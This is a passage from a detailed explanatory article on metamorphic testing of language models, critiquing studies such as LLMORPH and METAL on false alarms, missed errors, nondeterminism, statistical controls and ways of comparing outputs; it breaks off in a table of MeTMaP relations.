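Chen and Besenk tested small classifiers, partly by deleting words that strongly influenced the answer. When DistilBERT classified film reviews, 17.6% of these deletions changed its answer, but only 1.7% both changed the answer and passed the filter. They conclude that tests without a filter greatly overestimate how fragile the models are.

Part of this fall comes from the filter rejecting valid tests. People checked 297 variants, taken from several techniques, against the decisions of the entailment part of the filter. Of the 189 that it had accepted, 179 (95%) had kept their label. But so had 66 of the 108 that it had rejected, or 61%. (The published table appears to have two column headings the wrong way round, but these counts match the 94.7% that Chen and Besenk report.)

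If the 189 were typical of all accepted variants, the 95% rate means that about 5% of accepted variants had a new right answer, much as in the calculation with 1,000 variants. The best-performing techniques found verified failures in only 3.7% of their variants on average, so a few invalid variants could make up a large share of those failures. The threshold of 0.08 is also very low, and Chen and Besenk chose it partly based on how many failures it would retain. One of their own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Its entailment score of 0.65 is well above the threshold, though many readers would no longer call the sentence positive.

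In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) count a change to a question as valid if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They do not use similarity as a substitute for the right answer. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge validity for 2,400 altered questions with typing errors, missing minor words, or words wrongly split or joined. GPT-5 found only five invalid ones, about 0.2%. The problems came from changes that affected phrases like "greater than", or removed an "of" or "to" that linked two quantities.

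Changing spelling and spacing is much less likely to alter a sentence's right answer than replacing "frustrating" with "sparkling", so a low rate of altered answers is plausible. Some researchers rely on this without checking each text. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), for instance, tests language models as judges by changing only spelling and punctuation, and keeps the original labels without verifying them.

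But GPT-5's judgments may not be accurate enough to support a figure as precise as 0.2%. Three experts judged a smaller set of the altered questions for *Brittlebench*, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94%. It disagreed on the other 6%, which is thirty times the rate of invalid questions it reported. The most damaging word-level change lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 percentage points across six benchmarks. Invalid questions explain almost none of this fall if only 0.2% were invalid, but they could explain much of it if GPT-5 had missed an invalid question in most of the cases where the experts disagreed with it.

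## Half a million tests on three large language models

AEON's 500 texts came from tests of small classifiers, each trained for one task. A large language model can do many tasks because the instruction is part of the prompt, so a tester can try the same relation on several tasks. Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests of this kind, with 36 relations, four tasks and three models. They chose texts that already had labels so they could count the wrong answers that the tests missed.

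(561,267 is the number in the body of the paper. The conclusion gives 561,297, and the results tables, which are the source of the percentages below, add up to 549,548.)

### METAL, an earlier tool

Cho and colleagues knew of only one earlier work of this kind, METAL, a tool from the University of Adelaide. In *METAL*, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) tested Google's PaLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on six tasks, including sentiment analysis, question answering and summarization. METAL changes a text by, for example, swapping letters, replacing words with synonyms or removing sentences. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, it then checks whether the answer stays the same. For free-text answers to questions, it uses a similarity score with a threshold of 0.6.

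Hyun and colleagues did not check the violations by hand, and some of their test inputs were very poor. A language model they used to make the changes turned a question about what is "really bad for the body" into one about what is "truly regretful for the dead body". In another test, the product review "Nothing - All good for purpose." became "Nohin! All od fr purpe". The answer changed from positive to negative and METAL counted a violation, although many people would struggle to read the altered review.

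Hyun, Ali and Babar later used almost the same garbled review as an example of a "false-error" test case in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025). To correct for such cases, they multiply a relation's violation rate by the similarity between the original and altered texts. METAL already included a similar calculation. In their example, the garbling has a violation rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, so it scores 0.07. A milder change scores 0.33 × 0.87 = 0.29 and ranks higher. The score helps a tester choose between relations, but it doesn't show which violations are false alarms.

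### From 191 relations to 36

Cho and colleagues built their catalogue by going through 1,024 search results and taking 191 relations from the 44 papers that qualified. They left out papers that tested only for unfairness or bias. Many of the relations are similar. For example, one replaces any word with a synonym, another replaces only nouns, and a third replaces words only in the premise of an inference task. The researchers kept such relations separate because they might reveal different faults.

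The number of relations for a task is a poor measure of how much people have studied it. Sentiment analysis has the most, with 32, but 20 of those come from one paper. The 24 relations for translation come from 14 papers.

Cho and colleagues then chose 36 relations to run. They favoured relations that METAL had used, that suited several tasks, or that were easy to understand and therefore unlikely to be programmed wrongly. They also included some that apply to only one task. Because the 36 were not chosen at random, their average violation rate could be quite different from the average for all 191 relations in the catalogue.

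They took 1,000 texts for each of four tasks:

- *Question answering.* The model reads a passage and answers a question about it.
- *Natural language inference.* The model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither.
- *Sentiment analysis.* The model gives a short text a score for how positive or negative it is.
- *Relation extraction.* The model reads a passage, on average 182 words long, and names the relation between two things in it.

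Some inputs have two parts, such as a passage and a question. Where possible, the experiment tested each change three times on these inputs, applying it to the first part alone, the second part alone, and both together. As a result, question answering and inference account for about three quarters of all the tests.

The models were a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2.

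### How LLMORPH runs a test

In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe the tool they built for the experiment and give an example from the newer GPT-4o. A passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question is what geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown". LLMORPH added random spaces to the input and ran the prompt again, and this time GPT-4o answered "cirque".

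The answers differ, so LLMORPH reported a violation. The right answer is "unknown", because the passage says only that glaciers form in cirques. (Glaciers do in fact carve cirques, so the second answer is true, but it breaks the instruction to use only the passage.)

Some changes, such as adding spaces, are easy to program. Ordinary code or existing software libraries made the changes for 15 of the 36 relations, and Hermes 2 made the rest, including the misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul" in the question about Chile.

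Hermes 2 was also one of the models under test, and Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. By default, LLMORPH uses whichever model is under test to write the changes. METAL's results suggest that using the same model for both can affect the results, though not always in the same direction. On a scale that combines violations with the quality of the altered texts, PaLM's changes scored 0.09 when PaLM was tested, while changes from other sources scored 0.20 to 0.22. But GPT-3.5 did worst on its own changes, which scored 0.28, compared with 0.13 to 0.24 for the others.

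LLMORPH compares answers in different ways depending on the task. For inference, the two labels must be identical. Sentiment scores count as equal if they differ by at most 0.1. For free-text answers, LLMORPH computes the cosine similarity between vectors from a small model based on BERT, and treats the answers as equivalent if the similarity is above 0.8 and as different if it is below 0.4.

Cho and colleagues started from METAL's threshold of 0.6, looked at pairs of answers from a preliminary run, and chose the two thresholds that kept 75% of the real faults. With these settings, a pair that scores 0.6 is neither equivalent nor different, so it violates the relation whichever result the tester expected. They say they used separate thresholds to reduce false alarms, but both are stricter than a single threshold of 0.6 and should produce more violations. In *From Untestable to Testable*,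 a magazine column about the study, Terragni (2026) writes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle".

### How often the tests reported a violation

The violation rate averaged 18% across the 36 relations, with a median of 15%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3.1 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Rates varied more by task than by model, with 12% for question answering, 17% for inference, 25% for sentiment and 32% for relation extraction. They varied most by relation, as these examples show.

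| Change to the text | Expected result | Tasks | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Same answer | All four | 10% |
| Change the capitalization | Same answer | All four | 10% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | All four | 17% |
| Misspell a word | Same answer | All four | 20% |
| Replace some characters at random | Same answer | All four | 23% |
| Remove keywords | Different answer | All four | 39% |
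| Join two premises that each imply the hypothesis | Same answer | Inference | 2% |
| Swap two things in a one-way relation | Opposite relation | Relation extraction | 80% |

One relation requires the model to give the same answer when LLMORPH sends it the same text twice, but 10% of these tests still failed, the same rate as when LLMORPH changed the capitalization. Some violations under other relations are therefore probably unrelated to the change in the text, and when Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests, many passed on some of the runs. The rates for different relations are only roughly comparable, because relation extraction, the task with the most violations, makes up a larger share of the tests with unchanged text.

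The highest rate comes from a rule about direction. If one person is another's father, swapping the two names should change the answer from "father" to "son" or "daughter". Presumably the models often gave the same answer whichever name came first. Cho and colleagues list this rule among the most useful because it produced many violations, few of them false alarms.

The rates for single relations are less reliable than they look, because the published columns sometimes disagree. For example, one column gives a violation rate of 6% for the rule that swapping the two things in a symmetrical relation should not change the answer. Two other columns, which split the same violations by whether the source output was right, add up to 49%. The totals for tasks and models are more consistent, differing by no more than about two percentage points.

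### Wrong answers that the tests missed

Every source input had a label, so Cho and colleagues could divide the tests into four groups. A source output counts as right in this table if it matches the label.

| | Source output right | Source output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **No violation** | 53% | 27% |
| **Violation** | 11% | 10% |

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The source output was wrong in 37% of the tests, made up of 27% that reported no violation and 10% that reported one. The tests therefore missed about 73% (27 / 37) of the wrong source outputs. These percentages are averages across relations, tasks and models. Counting every test equally, using the results for each task, gives about 76%. GPT-4 had the fewest wrong source outputs, but the tests missed the largest share of them, about 81%, compared with about 78% for Llama 3.1 and 72% for Hermes 2.

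A test that misses three quarters of wrong outputs could still be useful if it rarely reported a violation when the source output was right. Overall, the tests reported violations for about 27% of wrong source outputs (10 / 37) and 17% of right ones (11 / 64). Most of this difference disappears within individual tasks, so a violation is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than the overall rates suggest.

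| Task | Source outputs that were wrong | Missed | Violation rate when the source output was wrong | Violation rate when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 24% | 88% | 13% | 12% |
| Inference | 29% | 79% | 21% | 18% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 72% | 28% | 27% |
| Relation extraction | 87% | 66% | 34% | 31% |

Within each task, violations were almost as common for correct source outputs as for incorrect ones. The overall gap arises mainly because relation extraction has both the most violations and the most outputs that don't match the label. These rates come from rounded figures, so differences of one or two points mean little.

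This affects one use that Cho and colleagues suggest for LLMORPH. To reduce labelling, a tester could run the metamorphic tests first and label only the inputs that caused violations. On these figures, the model's answers to those inputs would be hardly more likely to be wrong than its answers to inputs picked at random from the same task. The tester might still find wrong answers to the altered texts. One relation may also do much better than the average of all 36, but the published figures for each task don't show whether any does.

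The labels aren't perfect either. The relation extraction dataset often lists several correct relations for a pair, and Cho and colleagues picked one at random as the label. An answer that names another correct relation, or words the same one differently, can therefore count as wrong. This probably explains much of the 87%, and it means that some of the 27% were correct answers rather than missed faults. The comparison is cleaner for inference, where the model must choose one of three labels, and the tests missed 79% there.

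### Why related inputs share errors

A wrong answer usually has a cause, and a small change to the text often doesn't remove it. If GPT-4o had confused glaciers forming in cirques with glaciers forming cirques, it could have given the same wrong answer, "cirque", with and without the extra spaces. Cho and colleagues explain the 27% in the same way.

Difference relations can miss errors in another way. Suppose a model wrongly labels a premise and hypothesis "neutral" when the right answer is "entailment". The tester negates the hypothesis, and the model correctly answers "contradiction". The answer has changed, as the relation requires, so the test passes despite the first error.

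Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated errors more directly. They asked models trivia and science questions and, for each wrong answer, sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called the wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as it. They compared nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

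If this pattern also holds when the wording changes, metamorphic tests would miss a growing share of a model's errors as models improve. The tests missed a higher share of errors for GPT-4 than for Hermes 2, which fits this, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Tan and colleagues did not reword the questions, and a model that repeats an error when resampled might not repeat it when the question is paraphrased. However, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes errors that a model repeats across rewordings as a fundamental limitation of relations that check for a consistent meaning.

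Comparing different models may help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. A tester who put the same question to a second model would therefore have some chance of noticing a disagreement, but without a label they wouldn't know which model was right.

### Violations with a correct source output

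In 11% of the tests, LLMORPH reported a violation although the source output matched its label. Cho and colleagues call this the most interesting group, because a tester who checked only the source outputs against the labels would have found nothing wrong. The 11% is a share of all the tests and includes false alarms, although Cho and colleagues write in their introduction that metamorphic testing "identifies 11% of failures missed by traditional testing".

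Most of the false alarms should be in this group. If the source output is wrong, the test contains at least one fault, so a violation can't be a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that 38% of all violations were false alarms. Violations make up about 21% of the tests, so false alarms would make up about 8%. If the labels were reliable, all of these would come from the 11%, leaving about 3% of the tests with a new fault. The true figure could be higher, because some source outputs counted as wrong were really right, so some false alarms may belong to the other group.

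The comparison also understates how many faults labels can find. Cho and colleagues checked only the source output against the labels, while the metamorphic test used both outputs. Under most equivalence relations, a tester could check the follow-up output against the label too, as the AEON study did, and would then find many of the same faults.

### What the manual check found

To estimate how many violations were real, Cho and colleagues drew three at random for each combination of model, task and relation. There were 108 pairs of task and relation, so they could have drawn at most 108 × 3 × 3 = 972. They report checking 967 in the body of the paper, which fits this plan, but 937 in the introduction. The tool paper and Terragni's column also give 937. The three researchers divided the sample among themselves and looked at the inputs, the outputs and a description of the relation.

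They judged 62% of the violations to be real faults. This share was similar for all three models but varied a lot between relations and tasks. The tool paper by Cho and colleagues puts the share of false alarms at 0% to 70%.

Bad changes to the input, such as "apitpul", were the most common cause. Removing keywords from a passage can also change too little. If the sentence with the answer is still there, the answer should stay the same, even though the relation requires a different one.

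The same change can also suit one task better than another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building doesn't affect the answer. But replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the sentiment score, and the test would count a rise of more than 0.1 as a violation.

Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, failures to match "unknown" with an equivalent reply caused 31% of the false alarms. In relation extraction, pairs of correct answers such as "son" and "successor" caused 24%. Inference had no false alarms of this kind because its labels either match or don't. Sentiment scores are also easy to compare and caused few problems.

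Whether a violation counts as an error can also depend on whether the checker accepts the relation. One relation puts a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals and expects a stronger sentiment score. Cho and colleagues include it among the most useful relations, with a violation rate of 21% and few false alarms. But a model that gives "a great film" and "a GREAT FILM" the same score has arguably done nothing wrong, and a checker who thought so would call these violations false alarms.

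### Why 62% doesn't apply to every violation

The sample gave each combination of model, task and relation the same weight, however many violations it had produced. One relation, which swaps the two things in a one-way relationship, produced about 1,700 violations. Another, under which two texts implied by the same text should not contradict each other, produced at most 15. The researchers checked no more than nine violations of each.

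This was a sensible way to compare relations, because a few that produced many violations would otherwise have dominated the sample. But it can give a misleading average. In an invented example, relation A produces 9,000 violations, of which 40% are real, and relation B produces 1,000, of which 80% are real. An equal sample from each would give an estimate of 60%, but the true share is (3,600 + 800) / 10,000, or 44%.

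The error could also go the other way, for example if the relations with the most violations had the lowest rate of false alarms. To correct for this, a tester would multiply each combination's share of real faults by its number of violations, then add up the results. But with only three checked violations per combination, each share would be very uncertain.

### False alarms in earlier papers

Cho and colleagues compared their result with the false alarm rates in 15 earlier papers on testing language systems. Most of these papers give several rates, for different systems or settings. The table below shows the lowest and highest rates for each type of task.

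| Task | Papers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8 | 0% to 57% |
| Question answering | 4 | 0% to 38% |
| Finding names in a text | 1 | 2% to 20% |
| Working out which words refer to the same thing | 1 | 0% |
| Several tasks | 1 | 2% to 8% |

Several of the methods described earlier come from the translation papers, with rates of 22% to 30% for SIT, 9% to 23% for TransRepair, 0% to 22% for Purity, 16% to 38% for STP and 23% to 57% for PatInv.

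Cho and colleagues call their false alarm rate of 38% comparable to that of older systems and conclude that language models do not produce substantially more false alarms. This is a generous reading, because even the highest rate was below 38% in 11 of the 15 papers, and no question answering paper had a rate above 38%. However, the papers don't all count false alarms in the same way. SIT, for example, would have had more false alarms if it had excluded errors unrelated to the reported difference.

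The experiment also wasn't designed to keep false alarms low. Cho and colleagues applied many relations to tasks they weren't designed for, and used the same prompts and examples for each change across all tasks. A tester who adapted the relations to one task, or dropped the worst of them, could probably get fewer false alarms.

### Newer models

The three models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may have lower violation rates. Cho and colleagues recommended testing newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but Terragni's 2026 column still relies on the results from the original three.

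Smaller experiments suggest that newer models also change their answers, though less is known about how many of those changes are faults. Zheng and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with a tool called PromptOps, which alters yes-or-no questions in nine ways, such as adding typing errors or replacing words with synonyms. In some settings, over 30% of the answers changed, and in others only a few did. In their 2025 paper, Hyun and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro alongside Llama 3.1. Both models violated the expected relation most often when the test altered the appearance of characters or replaced words with synonyms chosen from the context. The high violation rate for these synonyms is hard to interpret, because they can easily change the right answer. Romanou and colleagues tested a still newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, but they measured accuracy against known answers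 instead of checking a relation between outputs.

Another problem is that the models in the main experiment had probably seen the old, public test datasets during training. Cho and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes answered very garbled inputs surprisingly well. A model that remembers a question can answer it correctly even when the altered text is unreadable, so passing the test doesn't show that the model can cope with garbled text. Newer models have had more opportunity to see these texts, which could partly explain a lower violation rate.

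Terragni recommends that developers run the tests whenever they change a model or prompt and watch for a rise in the violation rate. They don't need to know how many violations are false alarms, as long as the false-alarm rate stays about the same. But a new model might word its answers differently. If the old one always wrote "unknown" and the new one sometimes writes "The passage does not say", the similarity score could produce more violations even though the answers are just as good. A developer would still need to read some violations from both versions before concluding that the new one was worse.

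## Violations that come and go when a test is repeated

The 10% violation rate that Cho and colleagues found with unchanged text can serve as a baseline for their other relations. The fairest comparison is with the relation that inserts extra words, because they ran both on all four tasks, about 11,200 times each. Inserting words gave a 17% violation rate. If the extra words had made no difference, the rate would presumably still have been about 10%, so they may explain only 7 of the 17 percentage points.

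### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones. This is called sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time.

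In practice, a model's output at temperature zero often isn't deterministic. In an experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

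The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it kept only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives the same result. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from different text, and the outputs can drift further apart.

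The order of the additions can change between runs because a server handles several users' requests together, and the way it divides up the additions depends on how many requests there are. A user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab gives this explanation, and so does *LLM-42* (2026). Another common explanation is that graphics processors do many additions at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for language models, because the same computation on the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result each time.

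When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the number and type of graphics processors could also change a model's responses. The effect was strongest in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning. According to earlier work cited in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the variation can also change the final answers that a metamorphic test compares.

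*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that software for running models has begun to adopt routines like Thinking Machines Lab's. But someone testing a model through a company's online service usually can't choose these routines. Cho and colleagues don't report the temperature they used, so the 10% could come from sampling, rounding or both.

### Faults that occur by chance

Zheng and colleagues warn that a violation may be a genuine defect or ordinary random variation. It can also be both. Suppose a model answers "neutral" to an inference question and "entailment" to a perfect paraphrase of it. Only one label is right, so at least one answer is wrong, even if the paraphrase didn't cause the change and the model's answers to the original wording would have varied too. Random variation causes a false alarm only when both answers are acceptable, such as "son" and "successor".

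Chance variation can lead a developer to the wrong explanation for a violation. They might conclude that the model handles paraphrases badly when its answers vary even if the same question is repeated word for word.

The size of the problem depends on how unsure the model is. If it gives answer i to the source input with probability pᵢ and to the follow-up input with probability qᵢ, a single comparison for identical answers reports a violation with probability

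1 − Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

If the change to the text has no effect, each qᵢ equals pᵢ, and the probability of failing a test becomes 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ². A model that answers "neutral" 70% of the time and "entailment" 30% of the time would then fail 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 42% of these tests.

### Ten runs of each failed test

Cho and colleagues reran the 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same texts, making ten runs in all. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six runs and 28% in all ten. They concluded that flakiness, the tendency of a test to pass in some runs and fail in others without any change to the program, "is not a major concern", and that the violations were not due to randomness.

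These results don't fully support that conclusion, partly because they leave out the tests that passed the first time. The full breakdown implies that about 38% of the repeat runs passed. Assuming that the first run was no different from the later ones, about as many tests should have passed at first and failed on a repeat as did the reverse. That would be about 38,000 tests, or 8% of those that originally passed. A second run of the whole experiment would then have reported about the same number of violations, but more than a third of them would have been in different tests. This matters mainly to developers who want a list of failures to fix, rather than just the overall rate.

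Cho and colleagues say they repeated only the failed tests to limit computation. But repeating those 99,099 tests nine times took almost 892,000 runs, while repeating every test once would have taken only 561,267.

The repeats also have no control. They show how often the source and follow-up outputs disagreed, but not how often two outputs from the same source input would have disagreed. A test can fail in most runs even if changing the text has no effect. For example, if a model picks at random from the same four equally likely answers for both inputs, the two outputs differ 75% of the time, and the test has a 92% chance of failing in at least six of ten runs. It has only a 6% chance of failing in all ten, so the 28% is better evidence of a lasting difference than the 62%.

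### False alarms that repeat

Even a lasting difference may not be a fault. Cho and colleagues also broke down the results by what their manual check had found.

| Result of the manual check | Failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real faults | 21% |
| All false alarms | 23% |
| False alarms from bad changes to the input | 46% |
| False alarms from comparing the outputs | 0% to 11%, depending on the type |

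(The first two figures are both below the 28% for all failed tests. This is probably because the manual sample gave every combination of model, task and relation the same weight.)

Cho and colleagues had not expected real faults and false alarms to be so similar, and they call the similarity a likely coincidence. A bad change to the input is the same in every run. If the changed text contains "the apitpul of Chile", the answer may well differ from the original each time. A false alarm from comparing outputs depends more on how the model words its answer. The model may write "The passage does not say" in one run and "unknown" in the next, and then the test passes.

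A tester who kept only the violations that occurred in every run would therefore gain very little. Of 100 violations like those in the manual sample, about 62 would be real faults and 38 false alarms. About 13 of the faults and 9 of the false alarms would appear in all ten runs. The share of real faults would be about 60%, down from 62%, and the tester would discard 49 of the 62 faults. Many of these would matter to users, since a model that answers a question wrongly three times in ten still gives some people the wrong answer.

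### Comparing the source with itself

A better use of repeated runs is to measure how much the outputs vary when the text stays the same, then check whether changing the text makes a difference beyond that. Guderlei and Mayer proposed this in 2007 as statistical metamorphic testing. The tester runs the original and changed inputs many times each and uses a statistical test to compare the two sets of outputs.

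They tried this on a randomized program that computed a function related to the normal distribution. In *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation* (2010), Yoo applied it to simulated annealing, a search method that makes random choices to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre solution. The program had to choose the most valuable set of features for the next version of some software without exceeding a budget. Reordering the list of features shouldn't matter, but two runs could still reach solutions of different value. Yoo therefore ran the program repeatedly on the original and reordered lists and tested whether the values differed overall. If they did, a fault was likely but not certain.

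Text has no obvious equivalent of a solution's value. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use similarity scores instead:

1. They sample the same number of outputs for the source input and the follow-up input.
2. They measure the similarity of every pair of source outputs, which shows how much these vary on their own.
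3. They measure the similarity of every source output to every follow-up output, and calculate how far this second set of scores differs from the first.
4. They pool all the outputs, divide them at random into two new groups of the same size, and repeat the calculation many times.

The p-value is roughly the share of these random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If the change to the text had no effect, the real division should give a difference typical of the random ones, so a small p-value is evidence of an effect. The outputs have to be shuffled rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an output are not independent.

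For tasks with fixed labels, a tester can count disagreements instead. In this invented example, a model answers two inference questions and a paraphrase of each, ten times apiece.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the source: neutral / entailment | 7 / 3 | 9 / 1 |
| Answers to the paraphrase: neutral / entailment | 4 / 6 | 2 / 8 |
| Pairs of source answers that disagree | 21 of 45 (47%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |
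| Source and paraphrase answers that disagree | 54 of 100 (54%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |
| p-value | 0.37 | 0.0055 |

A single test would report a violation more than half the time for either question. But for question A, the model's answers to the source prompt differ from each other almost as often as they differ from its answers to the paraphrase, so there is little evidence that the paraphrase affects the answer.

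With so few answers, the tester can work out the p-value exactly. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 answers into two groups of ten. For question B, 1,012 of them split the neutral answers between the groups at least as unevenly as the real division, so the p-value is about 0.0055. For question A, 68,332 of them do, so the p-value is about 0.37.

(Comparing the two disagreement rates alone can be misleading. If the source gets six "neutral" answers and four "entailment", and the paraphrase always gets "neutral", the source disagrees with itself in 53% of pairs and with the paraphrase in only 40%. The paraphrase may have made the answers steadier, and the rates hide this. Counting how unevenly the labels are divided avoids the problem.)

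### Correcting for many tests

A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant, and question B's is well below that. But suppose the paraphrase was one of 36 relations the tester tried on this question. Even if none of them had an effect, each could have up to a 5% chance of producing a significant result. With 36 independent tests at that rate, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%.

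Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 36, or about 0.0014, and question B's p-value is no longer below it. The tester would need more runs. If 20 runs of each input gave the same proportions, 18 to 2 against 4 to 16, the p-value would be about 0.00002, well below the threshold. This would take 40 calls to the model instead of the two in an ordinary metamorphic test.

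The correction affects Rauba and colleagues' results. They asked nine models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play one of eight roles. Four roles were medical, such as a doctor or nurse, and should not have changed the advice much. The others included a comedian and a child. Of the 72 combinations of model and role, 18 had a p-value below 0.05, where chance would produce three or four. But only two were below 0.001, both for the comedian. If all 72 count as one set of tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0007, so at most those two would pass.

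The results also show why a tester needs the p-value as well as the size of the difference. For GPT-4, the doctor scored 0.22 and the "robot from the future" 0.15, but neither score was significant. With a limited number of samples, the score can be well above zero even when there is no real effect.

This approach would be impractical for individual tests in an experiment as large as Cho and colleagues'. Dividing 0.05 by 561,267 gives a threshold of about 0.00000009. With ten runs of each input, even a complete reversal, from ten "neutral" answers to ten "entailment", has a p-value of about 0.00001, which is still above the threshold.

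Testing each relation as a whole would take fewer calls. A tester could run 1,000 source inputs twice and their follow-up inputs once, which takes three calls per question instead of two. If the two source runs gave different answers on 100 questions, and the source and follow-up answers differed on 170, the relation would seem to have a real effect, but the tester wouldn't know which of the 170 violations it had caused.

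### What the control can't settle

If a model runs at temperature zero with routines that always add numbers in the same order, the source input gets the same answer on every run. Any change in the answer must then come from the change in the text. But the model may have found two answers almost equally likely, and then an extra space could have changed the answer as easily as the paraphrase did. A more useful control than rerunning the source is another small edit that shouldn't matter. FairMT did this by replacing words unrelated to gender to check whether a name had caused a difference in translation.

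A statistical test also cannot show whether the answer should have stayed the same. In question B, the paraphrase could have replaced "playing a guitar" with "performing on a guitar", which changes the correct label from neutral to entailment. The model would then have been right in 17 of its 20 answers, and the small p-value would reflect its correct response to the change in meaning.

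## When the output comparison is wrong

A test result is only as reliable as the program that compares the outputs, and that program can easily make mistakes when the outputs are free text. For example, Cho and colleagues' similarity score failed to match "unknown" with an equivalent reply.

### Five ways to compare two answers

The simplest methods are exact match and edit distance, the count of character edits that He, Meister and Su tried on translations. Cosine similarity works as it did in TransRepair's word list, except that each vector (or embedding) now represents a whole answer. As *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) writes the rule, a pair passes if

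cos(e(y), e(y′)) ≥ τ

where e(y) is the embedding of answer y and τ is the threshold.

An entailment model can check whether each answer follows from the other, as in Chen and Besenk's filter. The fifth method gives both answers to a language model, usually with the question, and asks it to judge whether they agree. (SIT's parse-tree distance compares only structure, so it can't do this job.)

Each method can go wrong in both directions.

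| Method | Equivalent answers it may call different | Different answers it may call equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "12" and "twelve" | "B" and "B", when the test has reordered the options |
| Edit distance | "12" and "twelve" (six edits) | "12" and "13" (one edit) |
| Cosine similarity | "unknown" and "The passage does not say" | "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug" |
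| Entailment in both directions | "1912" and "April 1912", when the question asks for a year | "a fresh perspective" and "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" |
| Language model as judge | "3 km" and "just under two miles" | "8 days" and "182 hours" (it should be 192) |

The drug example comes from a real test. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 for the full sentences, which concern trial participants with chest tightness. He also found that instructions with reversed meanings shared about 72% of their words with the originals, while faithful rewrites in fresh wording shared only about 6%. Reversing a sentence's meaning often takes a change of one word, but rephrasing it can take a dozen, so a method that mainly measures wording will tend to rate the reversal as closer to the original than the faithful rewrite.

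### MeTMaP: which sentence is closer?

In *MeTMaP*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) used metamorphic relations to test embeddings themselves. They focused on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model before the model answers. The system stores an embedding of each text in a vector database and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some systems also save old answers and reuse one when a new question looks similar. A person who asks how to turn an alarm off could receive the saved instructions for turning it on.

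Each MeTMaP test has three sentences. The base sentence might be "In 1865, an open sewer system replaced the underground sewers." The equivalent sentence moves the date to the end. The contradicting sentence keeps the original order but changes the date to 3016. MeTMaP computes an embedding of each sentence, and the test passes if the base is closer to the equivalent sentence than to the contradicting one.

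The eight relations are eight ways for the meaning to change while most of the wording stays the same.

| Relation | Example, shortened |
|---|---|
| Word swap | "The only industry is light farming" becomes "The light industry is only farming" |
| Object substitution | A book that was unreadable to Carl becomes unreadable to Richard |
| Action substitution | "We know" becomes "we be" |
| Negative expression | "I appreciate it" becomes "I do not appreciate it" |
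| Word deletion | "In 2012, Jordan started all 16 games" loses "In 2012" |
| Quantifier substitution | 1865 becomes 3016 |
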